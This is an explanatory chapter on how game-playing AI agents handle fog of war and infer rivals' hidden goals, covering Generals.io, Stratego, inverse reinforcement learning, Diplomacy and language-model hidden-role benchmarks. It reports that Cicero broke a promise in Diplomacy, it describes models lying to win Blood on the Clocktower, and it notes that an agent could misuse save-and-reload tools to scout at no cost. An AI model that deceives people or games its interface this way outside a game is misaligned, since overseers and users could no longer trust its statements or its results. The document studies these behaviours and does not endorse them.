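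The two best-known learning agents of 2019 trained heavily against old opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game with fog of war. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then trained in a league. Some agents in the league trained to be strong all-round players, while others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in them. OpenAI Five used no human games and played against both its current self and earlier versions. As Straka and colleagues note, it received many hand-designed rewards during play as well as one for winning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists 480 to 1,536 graphics processors for updating the network and at least 80,000 ordinary processors for playing the games.

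In training, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both used information that they didn't have during a match. AlphaStar's value network, which estimated who was winning, received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. OpenAI Five's reward subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which depended partly on gold and experience that the fog could hide.

This is legitimate because neither the value estimate nor the reward chooses moves. The policy does, and it received only its own side's observations. The value estimate just gives the program something to compare the result with when it works out the advantage. If $v(s)$ is an estimate based on the full state $s$, subtracting it from the result changes the average update by

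$$v(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h) \;=\; v(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid h) \;=\; 0$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ given the player's record $h$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. The average direction of learning stays the same, but a better estimate removes a lot of noise. Suppose an agent makes a sensible move and then loses to a huge army it couldn't have seen. A value network that saw the army already expected the loss, so training doesn't blame the move.

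The proof assumes that the program learns from final results. Many programs partly replace the final result with value estimates from later in the game. In that case, a value network that receives only the true position can give misleading estimates. The same position is worth more to a player who has scouted it than to one who hasn't, so the network also needs what the player has seen as input.

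Language models were still weak at the original StarCraft in autumn 2026. In October, McPheeters (2026) reported in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* that programs written by GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models, won only 7% of their games against three top human-written programs. Swerdlow found in *Brood War Bench* that no model playing the game directly got beyond beginner level.

### A Generals.io agent that learns only from wins and losses

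Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent with far fewer resources, using four graphics processors for seven days, no human games and no pool of old opponents. One network of about 15 million parameters played both sides. The only reward came from winning or losing, and a game that reached 2,048 turns counted as a draw.

The network isn't recurrent. The program around it keeps a memory in a fixed format and passes that memory to the network every turn, mostly as 38 "channels", each a grid the size of the map:

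| Input | Contents |
|---|---|
| Present view | Visible armies, the owner of each visible cell, and which cells are in fog |
| Terrain and bases | Every mountain, castle and general the agent has seen so far |
| Last sightings | The number of enemy units last seen on each cell, and how long ago |
| Recent changes | Changes in both sides' visible armies on each cell over the last seven turns |
| Totals and clock | Both sides' land and army, the turn number, and the stage of the fifty-turn cycle |
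| Scoreboard history | The rival's total land and total army on each of the last 512 turns |

The age of a sighting is on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between five and ten turns counts for much more than that between 105 and 110. The scoreboard history enters the network separately from the map. It covers a little over four minutes of play, while self-play games average about 730 turns, or six minutes. The history can show when a rival stopped expanding or captured a castle, but nobody programmed the network to recognise these patterns.

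The network is a transformer that divides the map into 64 patches of three by three cells. Its *attention heads* combine information from different patches. The network then estimates the chance of winning and gives every possible order a probability. An *entropy bonus* rewards varied play, which keeps the agent from settling on a narrow strategy too early.

Training started with the two generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and on a full-sized map it would almost never find the enemy general, so it would have no wins to learn from. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, the distance increased, reaching 17 to 28 steps after five stages.

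On the public server, the agent used an average of its parameters rather than the latest ones:

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

$\theta_t$ is the network after training round $t$, and the average mostly reflects the last thousand rounds. Averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging choices, which is what happened in the bluffing example. But Straka and colleagues suggest it works for a similar reason, which is that the average still contains good responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets.

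The agent played on the public ladder for two months in 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against people rated 100 or more, it won 69.6%. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, since an equally strong player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The agent did no searching and took about 32 milliseconds per turn on a laptop.

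It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, long the best hand-written program. Human.exe does keep an explicit belief. It tracks armies through the fog along several possible routes and uses changes in the scoreboard to work out where the enemy general is. The two programs differ in almost everything else too, so these wins don't show that explicit beliefs are a handicap.

Straka and colleagues also tested several of their design choices. They measured the effects in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games:

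| Design choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Playing with averaged parameters | 65 points stronger on average after the early rounds, and still 32 points stronger at the end |
| Learning only from moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative | 150 to 250 points stronger after 24 hours of training |
| Extra rewards for leading in land and army (not used in the final agent) | 150 points stronger after 24 hours, falling to 90 after 48 |

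The second gain came mostly from speed. The network learns little from the many moves made after a game is already decided, so skipping them leaves time for more games. Changing the schedules for reducing the learning rate and the entropy bonus had little effect. None of these tests removed the remembered sightings or the 512-turn histories, so it isn't known how much of the agent's strength depends on them.

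### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces of Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of twelve types (a flag, bombs and ten kinds of soldier), and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. The program Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them, and Sokota and colleagues trained both through self-play. Early in training, they updated the networks in large steps and used a strong pull towards random moves to damp the cycles that self-play can cause. They later reduced both the pull and the step size. They found that weakening the pull too fast gave quick early gains but left the agent predictable, often easy to exploit and less able to learn.

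A separate belief network, trained after self-play ended, guesses the opponent's pieces. It learned from games between copies of the final agent, with every piece's true type available. This is another case of using hidden information only in training. The belief network has 57 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the network that chooses moves.

Its input includes the probability of each type for each of the opponent's pieces, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved them at random. It also includes clues from each piece's behaviour, such as whether it has ever fled from a revealed major or passed up a chance to attack one. A piece may flee because it is weak or because its owner wants it to look weak.

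During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. It samples possible sets of enemy pieces from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, it would draw about 50.
2. It tries every legal move with every sampled set, about 1,000 combinations in all. It plays each one forward for 40 moves, using its own move network for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated results for each legal move $m$ to get a value $\hat q(m)$, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
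4. It uses these values to adjust its original probabilities $\pi(m)$, and draws its move from the adjusted ones:

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(m)\ \propto\ \Big[e^{\hat q(m)}\,\rho(m)^{0.002}\,\pi(m)^{0.02}\Big]^{1/0.022}$$

Here $\rho$ is a policy of random moves. If two moves start with the same probability and the value of one is 0.02 higher, that move becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. If its value is 0.1 higher, it becomes about 94 times as likely.

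This amounts to one more step of self-play training, applied only to the current decision, so the program doesn't need the huge common-knowledge sets that made older search methods impractical. Kubicek and colleagues note that taking a single step limits both how much the search can harm play and how much it can improve it. Their own method takes many steps, and in Battleship it won over 80% of games against an opponent that didn't use it.

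Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search adds:

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Search, with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Search with the learned belief | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Search with the learned belief, but no pull towards the original move probabilities | 1.26 | 1733 |

The learned belief appears to help, although the margins of error for the two kinds of guess overlap slightly. The last version plays far worse than using no search. It relies on values that assume the opponent will play exactly like Ataraxos, which real opponents don't do.

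The move network is also very strong without any explicit belief. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, Sokota and colleagues first entered the network alone because they hadn't finished training the belief network. It won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The closest was against Pim Niemeijer, with 26 wins to 21 and 3 draws. In a second match, the version with search beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he now knew how the program tended to set up its pieces.

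Niemeijer is also the champion who lost to Ataraxos at full Stratego, with one win, four draws and 15 losses. He had three weeks to play the 20 games, knew the program wouldn't adapt to him and earned extra money for each win or draw. Top players said Ataraxos's pieces were hard to identify from the way they moved, and that the program always seemed to have the right piece in the right place.

DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), also learned from self-play with a damping pull. Its method kept the pull but moved its target, so that the target slowly followed the policy the agent had learned. The two systems also differ in how they play and what they cost:

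| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search during a match | Effectively none | About 1,000 simulated continuations per move |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Demonstration at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

These figures come from the makers of Ataraxos, who estimated DeepNash's cost partly from what one of its developers remembered. DeepNash also won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues say its opponents there were far below the top level. At the 2023 championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer. Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

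### Do these agents know what is hidden?

An agent can win without an accurate belief, like the one that can't tell a 30% risk from a 90% risk, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it represents. They often use a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a hidden fact from the network's internal activity. They record the activity along with the true answer, fit the probe on some games and test it on others. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to choose moves.

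Straka and colleagues looked at attention heads instead. Most of the 56 heads had no clear meaning, but one seemed to follow the hidden enemy general. In 2,048 self-play games, they compared the patch that received most of this head's attention with the general's true location:

| Stage of the game | Correct patch | Correct or neighbouring patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the armies meet | 3% | 23% |
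| After they meet, with the general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After the agent has seen the general | 94% | 99% |

A random guess would pick the correct patch 1.6% of the time and come within one patch 12% of the time. In one game, attention first formed a band at about the distance where an enemy general could start. After the armies met, it narrowed to a third of the map. It then settled on one area, although no new enemy had appeared, perhaps because a closer enemy would already have attacked.

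This is evidence that the network represents where the general might be, but random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Once an agent has met the enemy, the position of the enemy's land is a strong clue to where its general is, and Straka and colleagues didn't compare the head with a simple rule that uses this clue. They also didn't test whether disabling the head makes the agent play worse, and they say its causal role is unproven.

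Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, used a probe on a network that plays Indian rummy, a card game in which each player tries to form runs and sets from a hidden hand of 13 cards. The network won 53.9% of its games against the strongest earlier program, which models its opponent explicitly. The network takes a third of a millisecond per move, while the earlier program takes 2.4 seconds. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely to be in the opponent's hand included 47.2% of the true hand, or about six cards. Card counting, which treated all unseen cards as equally likely, found 37.3%, or about five.

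Mohan concludes that the network had learned to interpret the opponent's moves, but the probe's extra card may come partly from information the network was given directly. Players sometimes take a card from the face-up pile, and everyone sees which one. The network's input lists these cards, while the card counting, as Mohan describes it, gives them no special weight.

A better test also trains the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this with three mid-sized language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). When the hidden fact was how often an opponent chose each action, a probe on the raw input did nearly as well as one on the model's activity, because counting past actions is almost enough. When the hidden fact was the opponent's type, the raw-input probe did little better than chance,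 so the models must have computed part of that answer themselves.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probed a network for poker quantities such as the rank of a hand and the chance of winning. A two-layer probe was more accurate than a linear one, but it can also do more of the calculation itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the network represents these quantities.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that models with accurate beliefs can still play badly. In four of five tests, the probes gave better answers about the hidden facts than the models did when asked. Yet the models often failed to choose the best action for those beliefs, and choosing it would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to push it towards a particular belief, the chosen actions changed only slightly.

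An agent's representation of others also depends on whether it can use the information. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent networks to cook with many partners in the video game *Overcooked*. The networks came to represent how good each partner was at different tasks, but only when the networks could influence how tasks were divided. A probe may therefore find nothing simply because the agent had no use for the information.

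An agent's internal activity can also reveal its plans. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained a model on OpenAI Five's memory and found signs of subgoals minutes before the agent carried them out. An opponent can't look at that memory during a match and has to infer the agent's plans from the moves it sees.

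## From a rival's moves to a rival's intentions

A scout can count the units a rival keeps behind a mountain but can't see what the rival wants them for. The player has to infer the rival's goals from the moves it sees, which requires an assumption about how the rival chooses moves to suit its goals.

### Applying Bayes' rule to goals

Suppose a player thinks that a neighbour is aggressive with probability 0.2 and otherwise defensive. An aggressive neighbour would post troops at the border with probability 0.9. A defensive one would do so with probability 0.6, because it wants to guard the border. The player sees troops there:

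$$P(\text{aggressive} \mid \text{troops}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

The apparent preparation for an attack raises the probability of aggression only from 20% to 27%, because most defensive neighbours would also have posted troops on the border. An empty border would have been stronger evidence, lowering the probability to about 6%.

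Four independent sightings would bring the probability to 56%, though the same troops standing still for four turns hardly count as four.

For any goal $g$ and a series of moves $a_1, \dots, a_t$ made in situations $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the rule is

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g)$$

The term $P(a_k \mid s_k, g)$ is the chance that a rival with goal $g$ would make that move, which depends on how rationally it plays. A common assumption is that the rival is *noisily rational*, so that it usually picks good moves and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

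$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ measures how well move $a$ serves goal $g$. The rival moves at random when $\beta$ is zero and picks the best move more reliably as $\beta$ grows.

In the border example, $\beta = 1$ gives the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 if posting troops is worth 2.2 points more than not posting them to an aggressive neighbour and 0.4 points more to a defensive one. Keeping those values and changing only $\beta$ gives:

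| $\beta$ | Aggressive neighbour posts troops | Defensive neighbour posts troops | Belief in aggression after seeing troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | 99% | 69% | 26% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 88% | 22% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 20% |

A neighbour that moves at random reveals nothing about its goal. A neighbour that never makes a mistake also reveals nothing about it, because posting troops on the border is the best move for both goals. Seeing troops there is informative only because defensive neighbours sometimes fail to post them.

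### Goals that lead to the same moves

If two goals make every visible move equally likely, watching the rival for longer doesn't help. The player's belief stays where it started.

Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why even an agent that always plays optimally may not reveal its reward through its behaviour. First, an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any move, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Second, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, though this hardly matters because the agent still wants the same things. Third, and most seriously for a player, two quite different rewards can make the same behaviour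 optimal in the one situation the observer has watched. For example, a rival that wants a castle and a rival that wants the mountain pass beyond it will march down the same road until they reach the castle.

The problem gets worse without the assumption that the agent plays well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. In particular, if $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

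$$p(R) = (-p)(-R)$$

A neighbour that conquers territory may want territory and be good at getting it. It would make exactly the same moves if it wanted to lose territory and was wrong at every step about how to do so, although that explanation is implausible.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the agent has no preferences and just follows a fixed policy. This argument is only partly formal, because the measured simplicity of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either, since the reversed explanation fits those as well.

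Yet people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about rationality that don't come from observation alone. A game's rules provide some of these assumptions when they fix each side's goal, as in Generals.io but not in a wargame with secret winning conditions.

An observer can also learn little from the rules about what a language model is trying to do when it plays. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer can usually assume an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer what the animal believes from what it does. It is much less clear which drives a language model has, if any.

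### Ways to tell goals apart

Amin and Singh address this problem by letting the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. If the observer can set any rules of movement on a fixed set of states and actions, a few experiments recover everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a similar result for agents whose choices are random in a particular way. For such agents, two environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided they differ in the right way. In practice, the observer estimates the agent's policy from a limited number of moves, so the estimate can contain errors.

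A player can often change the situation during a game, even though it can't redesign the map. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that, in economics and finance, an observer could similarly follow one agent with a fixed goal as its environment changes.

In the border example, the player could test its neighbour by moving its own army back. Suppose a defensive neighbour, now with less to fear, would keep its troops at the border with probability 0.1, while an aggressive one would keep them there with probability 0.9. If the troops stay, the probability of aggression rises from 27% to 77%. If they leave, it falls to 4%. The test is risky because an aggressive neighbour might attack while the border is open. One that recognises the test could also withdraw for a few turns to pass it.

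A player can sometimes test a rival's strategy while giving up very little. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who always cooperates can't tell a tit-for-tat opponent from one who cooperates unconditionally, however many rounds they play. A single defection is enough to tell them apart, because only the tit-for-tat opponent will defect in the next round. Against that opponent, a player who defects once and then goes straight back to cooperating earns 5 points over the two rounds, instead of the 6 from cooperating in both.

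A rival can also reveal its goal by making a move that would lose it more than it gained if it had a different goal. Suppose the neighbour can destroy the only bridge into the player's land, and that being left in peace afterwards is worth 3 points to it. Without the bridge, a defensive neighbour loses 1 point in trade, while an aggressive one loses 5 because the bridge was its route of attack. Only a defensive neighbour gains by destroying the bridge, so a player who sees the neighbour do this can rule out aggression.

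Economists call this a costly signal. If both types of neighbour lost 1 point by destroying the bridge, both would destroy it and the player would learn nothing. The signal is informative only if one type loses more than the other. Either type loses almost nothing by promising peace, so a player shouldn't rely on a promise alone. The same is true of claims about strength in bargaining. Under fog, the player also has to be sure that there isn't a second bridge.

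### Unseen causes and misleading moves

A rival often responds to things the player can't see. To allow for this, the player has to average over the hidden possibilities:

$$P(a \mid g) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, P(a \mid s, g)$$

Suppose there is a 25% chance that a third player's army is hidden in the fog near the neighbour's border. A defensive neighbour posts troops with probability 0.9 if that army is there and 0.5 if it isn't, which averages to the 0.6 used before. An aggressive neighbour posts them with probability 0.9 either way.

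If the player now scouts the fog and finds the third army, the neighbour's troops are no longer evidence of aggression, and the probability of aggression returns to 20%. If the scout finds no army there, that probability rises to 31%. Either result changes how the player interprets the neighbour's troops, although the scout went nowhere near them. Without any scouting, seeing the troops raises the probability of a hidden third army from 25% to 34%.

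The rival also plays under fog. In Generals.io, an enemy army may pass two cells away from the player's general and march on. The rival can't see that far and may not have known the general was there, so the move doesn't show that it had other plans.

In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, moving a queen or bishop a long way can be an attack or a way of finding out what stands along its path. Stöhr and colleagues suggest that long moves are a sign of an aggressive opponent and short moves a sign of a defensive one. By this measure, StrangeFish2, which won the 2022 tournament, was defensive, although it was trying to capture the enemy king like every other serious program. Stöhr and colleagues didn't try to predict opponents' moves from these distances, so it isn't clear how useful the labels are.

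A rival that knows it is being watched can exploit the player's assumptions. Suppose an aggressive neighbour starts hiding most of its troops, so that they appear at the border with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. A player who still assumes 0.9 would see an empty border and put the probability of aggression at 6%. The correct probability is 30%, which is higher than it was before the player looked.

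Hiding troops is a disadvantage if they then take longer to reach the border, so a rival with little time to prepare its attack may have to post them in the open. As in the earlier bluffing game, how often each side should mislead depends on how far the other believes what it sees, and vice versa.

### Diplomacy and Cicero

The board game Diplomacy has no fog of war, so players can see every army and fleet, but they cannot see their rivals' intentions. Seven powers compete for Europe without dice. Players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. An army next to a border may be about to cross it, or it may be there to support the neighbour's own attack, as its owner has promised.

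Meta's Diplomacy team built Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). A network trained on human games predicted each power's orders from the board and the messages so far. Cicero then adjusted those predictions towards orders that would benefit the power giving them:

$$\pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tau_i(a)$ is the probability that a person in power $i$'s position would give order $a$, and $Q_i(a)$ is that power's expected gain from the order. The model adds human habits to the noisily rational rival from the border example. Its prediction stays close to what people usually do when $\lambda$ is large and moves toward the order with the highest expected gain as $\lambda$ shrinks.

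Cicero chose its own orders to do well against these predictions. It then wrote messages based on the orders it planned to give and those it wanted the other player to give. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Meta's researchers said they had trained Cicero to be largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI deception*. In one game they describe, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed it.

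Other broken promises are harder to interpret. A message based on Cicero's current plan is accurate when sent, but Cicero can still change the plan before the orders are due. An observer may be unable to tell such a change from a lie. The North Sea case is clearer because Cicero made its agreement with Germany before its promise to England.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents on the board and was good at predicting what they would do, but it was limited at both deception and persuasion. It therefore doesn't seem to have won mainly by deceiving people.

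### Hidden roles in Blood on the Clocktower

In hidden-role games, everyone knows what each side wants, but some players don't know who is on which side. Blood on the Clocktower divides its players into a good team and a smaller evil team led by a Demon. Only the evil players know who is on each team. Each player also has a special role, and many roles give their players information. Every day, the players vote on whom to execute, and every night, the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

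Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games between language models, with copies of one model playing the whole good team and copies of another playing the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) had the highest rating, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That gap corresponds to winning about 92% of the games between them.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One of the Demon's teammates had a power that worked even after death, so it suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player whose role identifies executed players confirmed the accusation. The good players then trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and the evil team won.

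The good players had treated the accusation as a costly signal. Exposing an evil player looks like something only a good player would do, because the evil team should lose a member it needs. Here the evil team lost very little. All the evidence was true, and the good players' only mistake was to overestimate that loss.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 played the good team. One good player was the Saint, whose execution would make the evil team win at once. The players had correctly identified the Demon and were about to execute it. The game would continue after that execution because an evil player would secretly become the new Demon. She joined in the accusations and proposed a rigged test, arguing that if the game continued, the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. The Saint agreed to the test.

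The test couldn't distinguish an honest Saint from a lying one, because the heir meant the game would continue either way. Its likelihood ratio was 1, as it is for troops when both kinds of neighbour always post them. The good players couldn't see this without knowing about the heir.

An overall rating doesn't show whether a model wins by lying well or by detecting lies. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the project, reports that OpenAI's lead came mainly from games on the good side. Its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models were almost equally good at playing evil. The project has published 538 games with every player's private reasoning, so researchers can compare what a player planned with what it said.

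The ratings don't separate reading intentions from the other skills the game needs, such as tracking many claims and working out which contradict each other. Each team also consisted of copies of the same model, which may make it easier for teammates to coordinate than in a mixed group. Patel picked the two games above because they were striking, so they show what these models can do but not how often they do it.

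Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that when a hidden-role game has only two sides, every suspicious remark points to the same hidden team. A model that has learned from its training text how guilty people sound can then do well without considering what its opponents want. Mittal therefore adds a third side to the game Werewolf, a Jester. In the usual version of this role, the Jester wins by getting the others to vote it out. A player who sounds guilty may then be a Jester trying to attract suspicion rather than a werewolf failing to avoid it.

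### Learned models of other players

A program can also learn to predict other players from examples. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) sorts these methods by what they estimate. Some, like the strategy libraries described earlier, update the probability of each possible type of player. Others estimate the rival's next subgoal, its reward function or its whole policy.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, is an influential early example. It describes a network trained to predict what simple agents would do next as they moved around small grids. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, and another summarised its behaviour in the current one. In one test, the researchers moved an agent's target while the agent couldn't see it. The network predicted that the agent would tend to go to the old location,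 even though the network's own input showed that the target had moved. That input covered the whole grid, which a player under fog can't see.

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) dealt with that restriction in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, their program learned to reconstruct what the other agents saw and did from its own observations and actions alone. During play, it no longer had the others' information and relied on the summary it had learned to make. It earned higher rewards than programs without this kind of model.

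Both methods learn from behaviour, so both have the limit described earlier. A network may predict every step of a march towards the castle without being able to determine whether the rival wants the castle or the pass behind it.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how aggressive, cautious or deceitful people behave, so they can form a detailed guess about a rival after very few moves. But they may also keep that guess when the rival's moves no longer fit it, and a winning record can't show whether this is happening.

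*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) therefore tests language models against programmed opponents whose rules for changing their behaviour are known exactly. It scores the models' payoffs separately from their forecasts of the opponent's next action and their reports of what the opponent believes. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to forecast the opponent's actions. It did better when they told it what kind of opponent it faced, but without that information the improvement varied from one opponent to another. The model seems to have applied a description of its rival more reliably than it worked one out from the rival's moves.

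*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies how models reason about repeated games in which players cooperate or defect. The researchers measured how well the models identified the opponent's strategy, and how likely they were to choose the best action, before and after reasoning in writing. The reasoning helped the models turn their beliefs into actions, whether or not those beliefs were correct. In one round that the researchers traced sentence by sentence, the reasoning about the opponent developed largely separately from the reasoning that led to the action.

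Over many games against tit-for-tat, the models' beliefs split into two clusters. Tit-for-tat is hard to recognise because its moves depend on the other player's. It looks like an unconditional cooperator to a player who always cooperates, and like an unconditional defector from the second round on to a player who always defects.

Some choices have nothing to do with the rival. In the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues described earlier, the models chose between actions labelled with letters. When they had to rely on a belief they hadn't put into words, they gave too much probability to the action labelled A, even after the researchers changed the order of the options. Writing the belief into the prompt removed most of this bias.

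A program built around a language model can also test its guesses about a rival. *SAGE* (2026) describes a player for Goofspiel, in which two players bid cards from 1 to 5 for prizes of different values and can use each card only once. In one game, the equilibrium strategy was to bid the 5 for the biggest prize with 99% probability. SAGE estimated a 94.1% probability that its opponent was "sacrificial", meaning that it would bid low on large prizes, so it bid only 2. If the guess had been wrong, SAGE would still have had the 5 for later. The opponent bid 1, and SAGE went on to win 14–1. In another game, SAGE ignored its hypothesis about the opponent because the opponent could bid only 3 or 4, and a bid of 5 would beat both.

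## How the observation interface decides what an agent can know

An agent has to know what moves a rival made before it can infer the rival's goals from them. Where a person looks at a screen, a software player depends on an *observation interface*, the code that determines what information it receives, in what form, and whether it has to ask for it. Two agents playing the same game under the same fog can know very different things about a rival because their interfaces differ.

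### Three reasons for not knowing

Civilization VI is a strategy game in which players found cities, research technologies and compete for six kinds of victory, including military, scientific and cultural ones. Suppose an agent doesn't notice that a rival is about to win. There are three possible explanations:

- The rules hide the danger. Nothing the player has seen or could look up reveals it.
- The interface omits it. A person would see it on screen, but the code that describes the game to the agent leaves it out.
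- The agent doesn't ask. The interface would provide the information on request, but the agent never makes the request.

One can write the path from the game to the agent as a chain:

$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{rules}\ }\; o_t \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{interface}\ }\; \{g_q(o_t)\}_q \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{requests}\ }\; x_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state and $o_t$ is everything the rules let the player see at turn $t$. The interface can answer each possible query $q$ with $g_q(o_t)$, and $x_t$ is what the agent collects, including anything the interface sends unasked. Each step can lose information about the state but cannot add any, so an agent that makes every possible query still learns no more than $o_t$ contains.

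These problems also need different remedies. An agent can scout to find information that the rules hide, but only a programmer can add information that the interface omits. If the agent doesn't request information that is available, it may need different instructions, more practice, or an interface that sends the information automatically. A defeat alone doesn't show which problem caused it. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore logs every request that a language-model player makes in Civilization VI, to distinguish missing information from information the agent never requested.

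An interface can also reveal too much, as when a program accidentally receives the true map. Glama's *civ6-mcp*, a directory entry for the software behind CivBench, lists tools for saving and reloading a game. They help an agent recover from crashes, but an agent could also save the game, send out a scout, read its report and reload. It would keep the information, while reloading would undo whatever it spent on the scout. The entry also lists a tool that runs arbitrary code inside the game, but the tool's description doesn't state whether the fog limits what that code can read.

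### What a designer can change

The simplest choice is how far units can see. On a square grid, a cell with a sight range of 1 reveals 9 cells, counting itself, and one with a range of 5 reveals 121. If an army advances one cell per turn, the agent gets one turn's warning at range 1 and five at range 5. A longer range also helps the agent infer a rival's intentions. An agent that first sees an army next to its border can't tell whether the army is attacking or passing by, but an agent that has watched it for five turns has seen several moves that may fit one of those goals better than the other.

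Another choice is whether to keep old sightings and their dates. In the earlier example, an army each turn has a 70% chance of staying in its region and a 10% chance of moving to each of three others. If the agent sees the army in region A, the probability that it is there is 70% after one turn, 41% after three, 31% after five, and barely above the 25% of a blind guess after ten. If the record omits the date of the sighting, the agent can't tell which of these probabilities applies.

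The Generals.io agent described earlier relies on a program that always records the age of each sighting. In CivBench, the language model has to write much of its own memory. At the end of each turn, it fills in a diary, including a comparison with its rivals and predictions about what they will do. It can read old entries, but the tool returns only the latest five unless the agent requests more. If the agent leaves a sighting out of the diary, that information may be lost once the original report drops out of its context window.

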